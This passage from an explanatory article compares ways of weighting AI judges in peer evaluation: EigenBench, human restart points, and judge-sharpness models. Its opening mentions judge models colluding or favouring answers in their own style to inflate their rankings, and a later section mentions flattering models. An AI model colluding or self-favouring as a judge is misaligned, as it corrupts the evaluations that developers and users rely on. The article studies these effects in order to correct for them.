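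Models could produce a milder form of this effect without intending to collude. Suppose six models write in one style and two in another, and every judge gives answers in its own style three times the strength of the others. A judge from the larger group then gives its own side 90% of its trust, and a judge from the smaller group gives its own side 50%. With equal votes, a model in the larger group scores 1.33 times as much as one in the smaller group, and EigenBench's weighting of the votes raises this ratio to 1.67. As in Aaronson's example, both groups are equally biased, and the difference in scores comes only from their sizes.

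### Adding people as restart points

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues describe a version that gives human judges a fixed influence. With probability p(k), the random walk ignores the current judge and moves to a model picked according to the trust values of human k. Otherwise it continues as before. In matrix form, the new table is

(1 − sum of p(k)) × T + sum of p(k) × H(k)

where every row of H(k) contains the trust values of human k. The people judge but are not ranked, so their influence does not depend on what the models think of them. They play the part of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, except that they spread their trust over all the models instead of vouching for a fixed few.

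If a person who rates all five models equally joins the collusion example, the colluders' share falls from 89% to 75% when the restart probability is 15%. When it is 50%, their share falls to 55%, below the 62% they would get if the five models had equal votes and no person took part.

Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, varying the influence of each. Without any human influence, the scores were generally between those each person would have produced alone. With only two people, this is weak evidence that the models' consensus is close to a human one. The experiment also doesn't settle which people should serve as restart points, a choice that matters more as their influence grows.

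### When good members are poor judges

The slides for the conference talk state the premise as ["kinder models are also better judges of kindness"]. In the paper, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that whether this holds probably depends on the constitution, and that plainspoken models may be no better than others at recognising plain speech. The premise looks even weaker if a constitution describes a fault. A developer who wanted to find the most flattering model would give the most votes to the most flattering models, which may be the least likely to notice flattery.

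Two papers from 2026 weight judges without using an eigenvector. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model, here called sharpness. Judge k prefers option i to option j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))))

where s is an option's score on the logarithmic scale and γ(k) is the judge's sharpness. If two scores differ by 1, a judge with a sharpness of 3.5 prefers the better option 97% of the time, while one with a sharpness of 0.05 is almost guessing. The method estimates the scores and the sharpness together, so judges who rarely follow the common ranking have little influence on it. A model's popularity as a candidate does not affect the weight of its judgments, and the judges need not be candidates at all.

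Many of Xu and colleagues' judges were also candidates, so their results provide a rough test of EigenBench's premise. The table shows seven judges from their pool, which they deliberately filled with mostly weak judges, alongside each judge's rank among 45 candidates.

| Model | Sharpness as a judge | Rank as a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (turbo version as judge) | 3.51 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 2.84 | 5 |
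| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.42 | 34 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63 | 17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.45 | 39 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.05 | 35 |

The best candidates here are also the sharpest judges, which gives the premise some support for general answer quality. But there are clear exceptions. Qwen2.5 7B was a sharper judge than Gemma 3n, which ranked 17 places higher as a candidate. GLM-4.5-Air ranked 22nd as a candidate but had a sharpness of about zero as a judge, and a rule that weighted judges by their own rank would have given its vote average weight.

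Weighting by sharpness did better than equal weights in this study. On answers from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with human voters, compared with 0.970 for the equal-weight ranking, which placed GPT-4 third instead of first. The gain is small because equal weights already worked well. In the pool of mostly weak judges, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but that reference came from applying the weighted method to all the data. In simulations, the equal-weight method's scores were biased because it ignored differences between judges, and more data reduced the estimated uncertainty of those scores without removing the bias.

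Sharpness measures agreement with the common ranking, not correctness. If many judges share a bias, it shapes the common ranking, and those judges look sharp because they agree with that ranking. The model assumes that judges make independent errors, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that no sharpness weights can fix. A programming expert and two general-purpose judges compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The expert prefers A to B, and the other two prefer B to A. All three judges follow the common ranking equally strongly, so they have equal weight, and A wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons with B. With more comparisons, the pooled ranking would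 still put B above A, and would look more certain.

EigenBench would help here only if the expert had earned a higher score as a candidate, and the two general-purpose judges would help determine that score too. Yu and colleagues instead split each judge's scores into a common part and a systematic disagreement. The common part is the plain average of the judges' scores, so it still ranks B first. The method reports the expert's disagreement separately, and the user has to decide whether to follow it.
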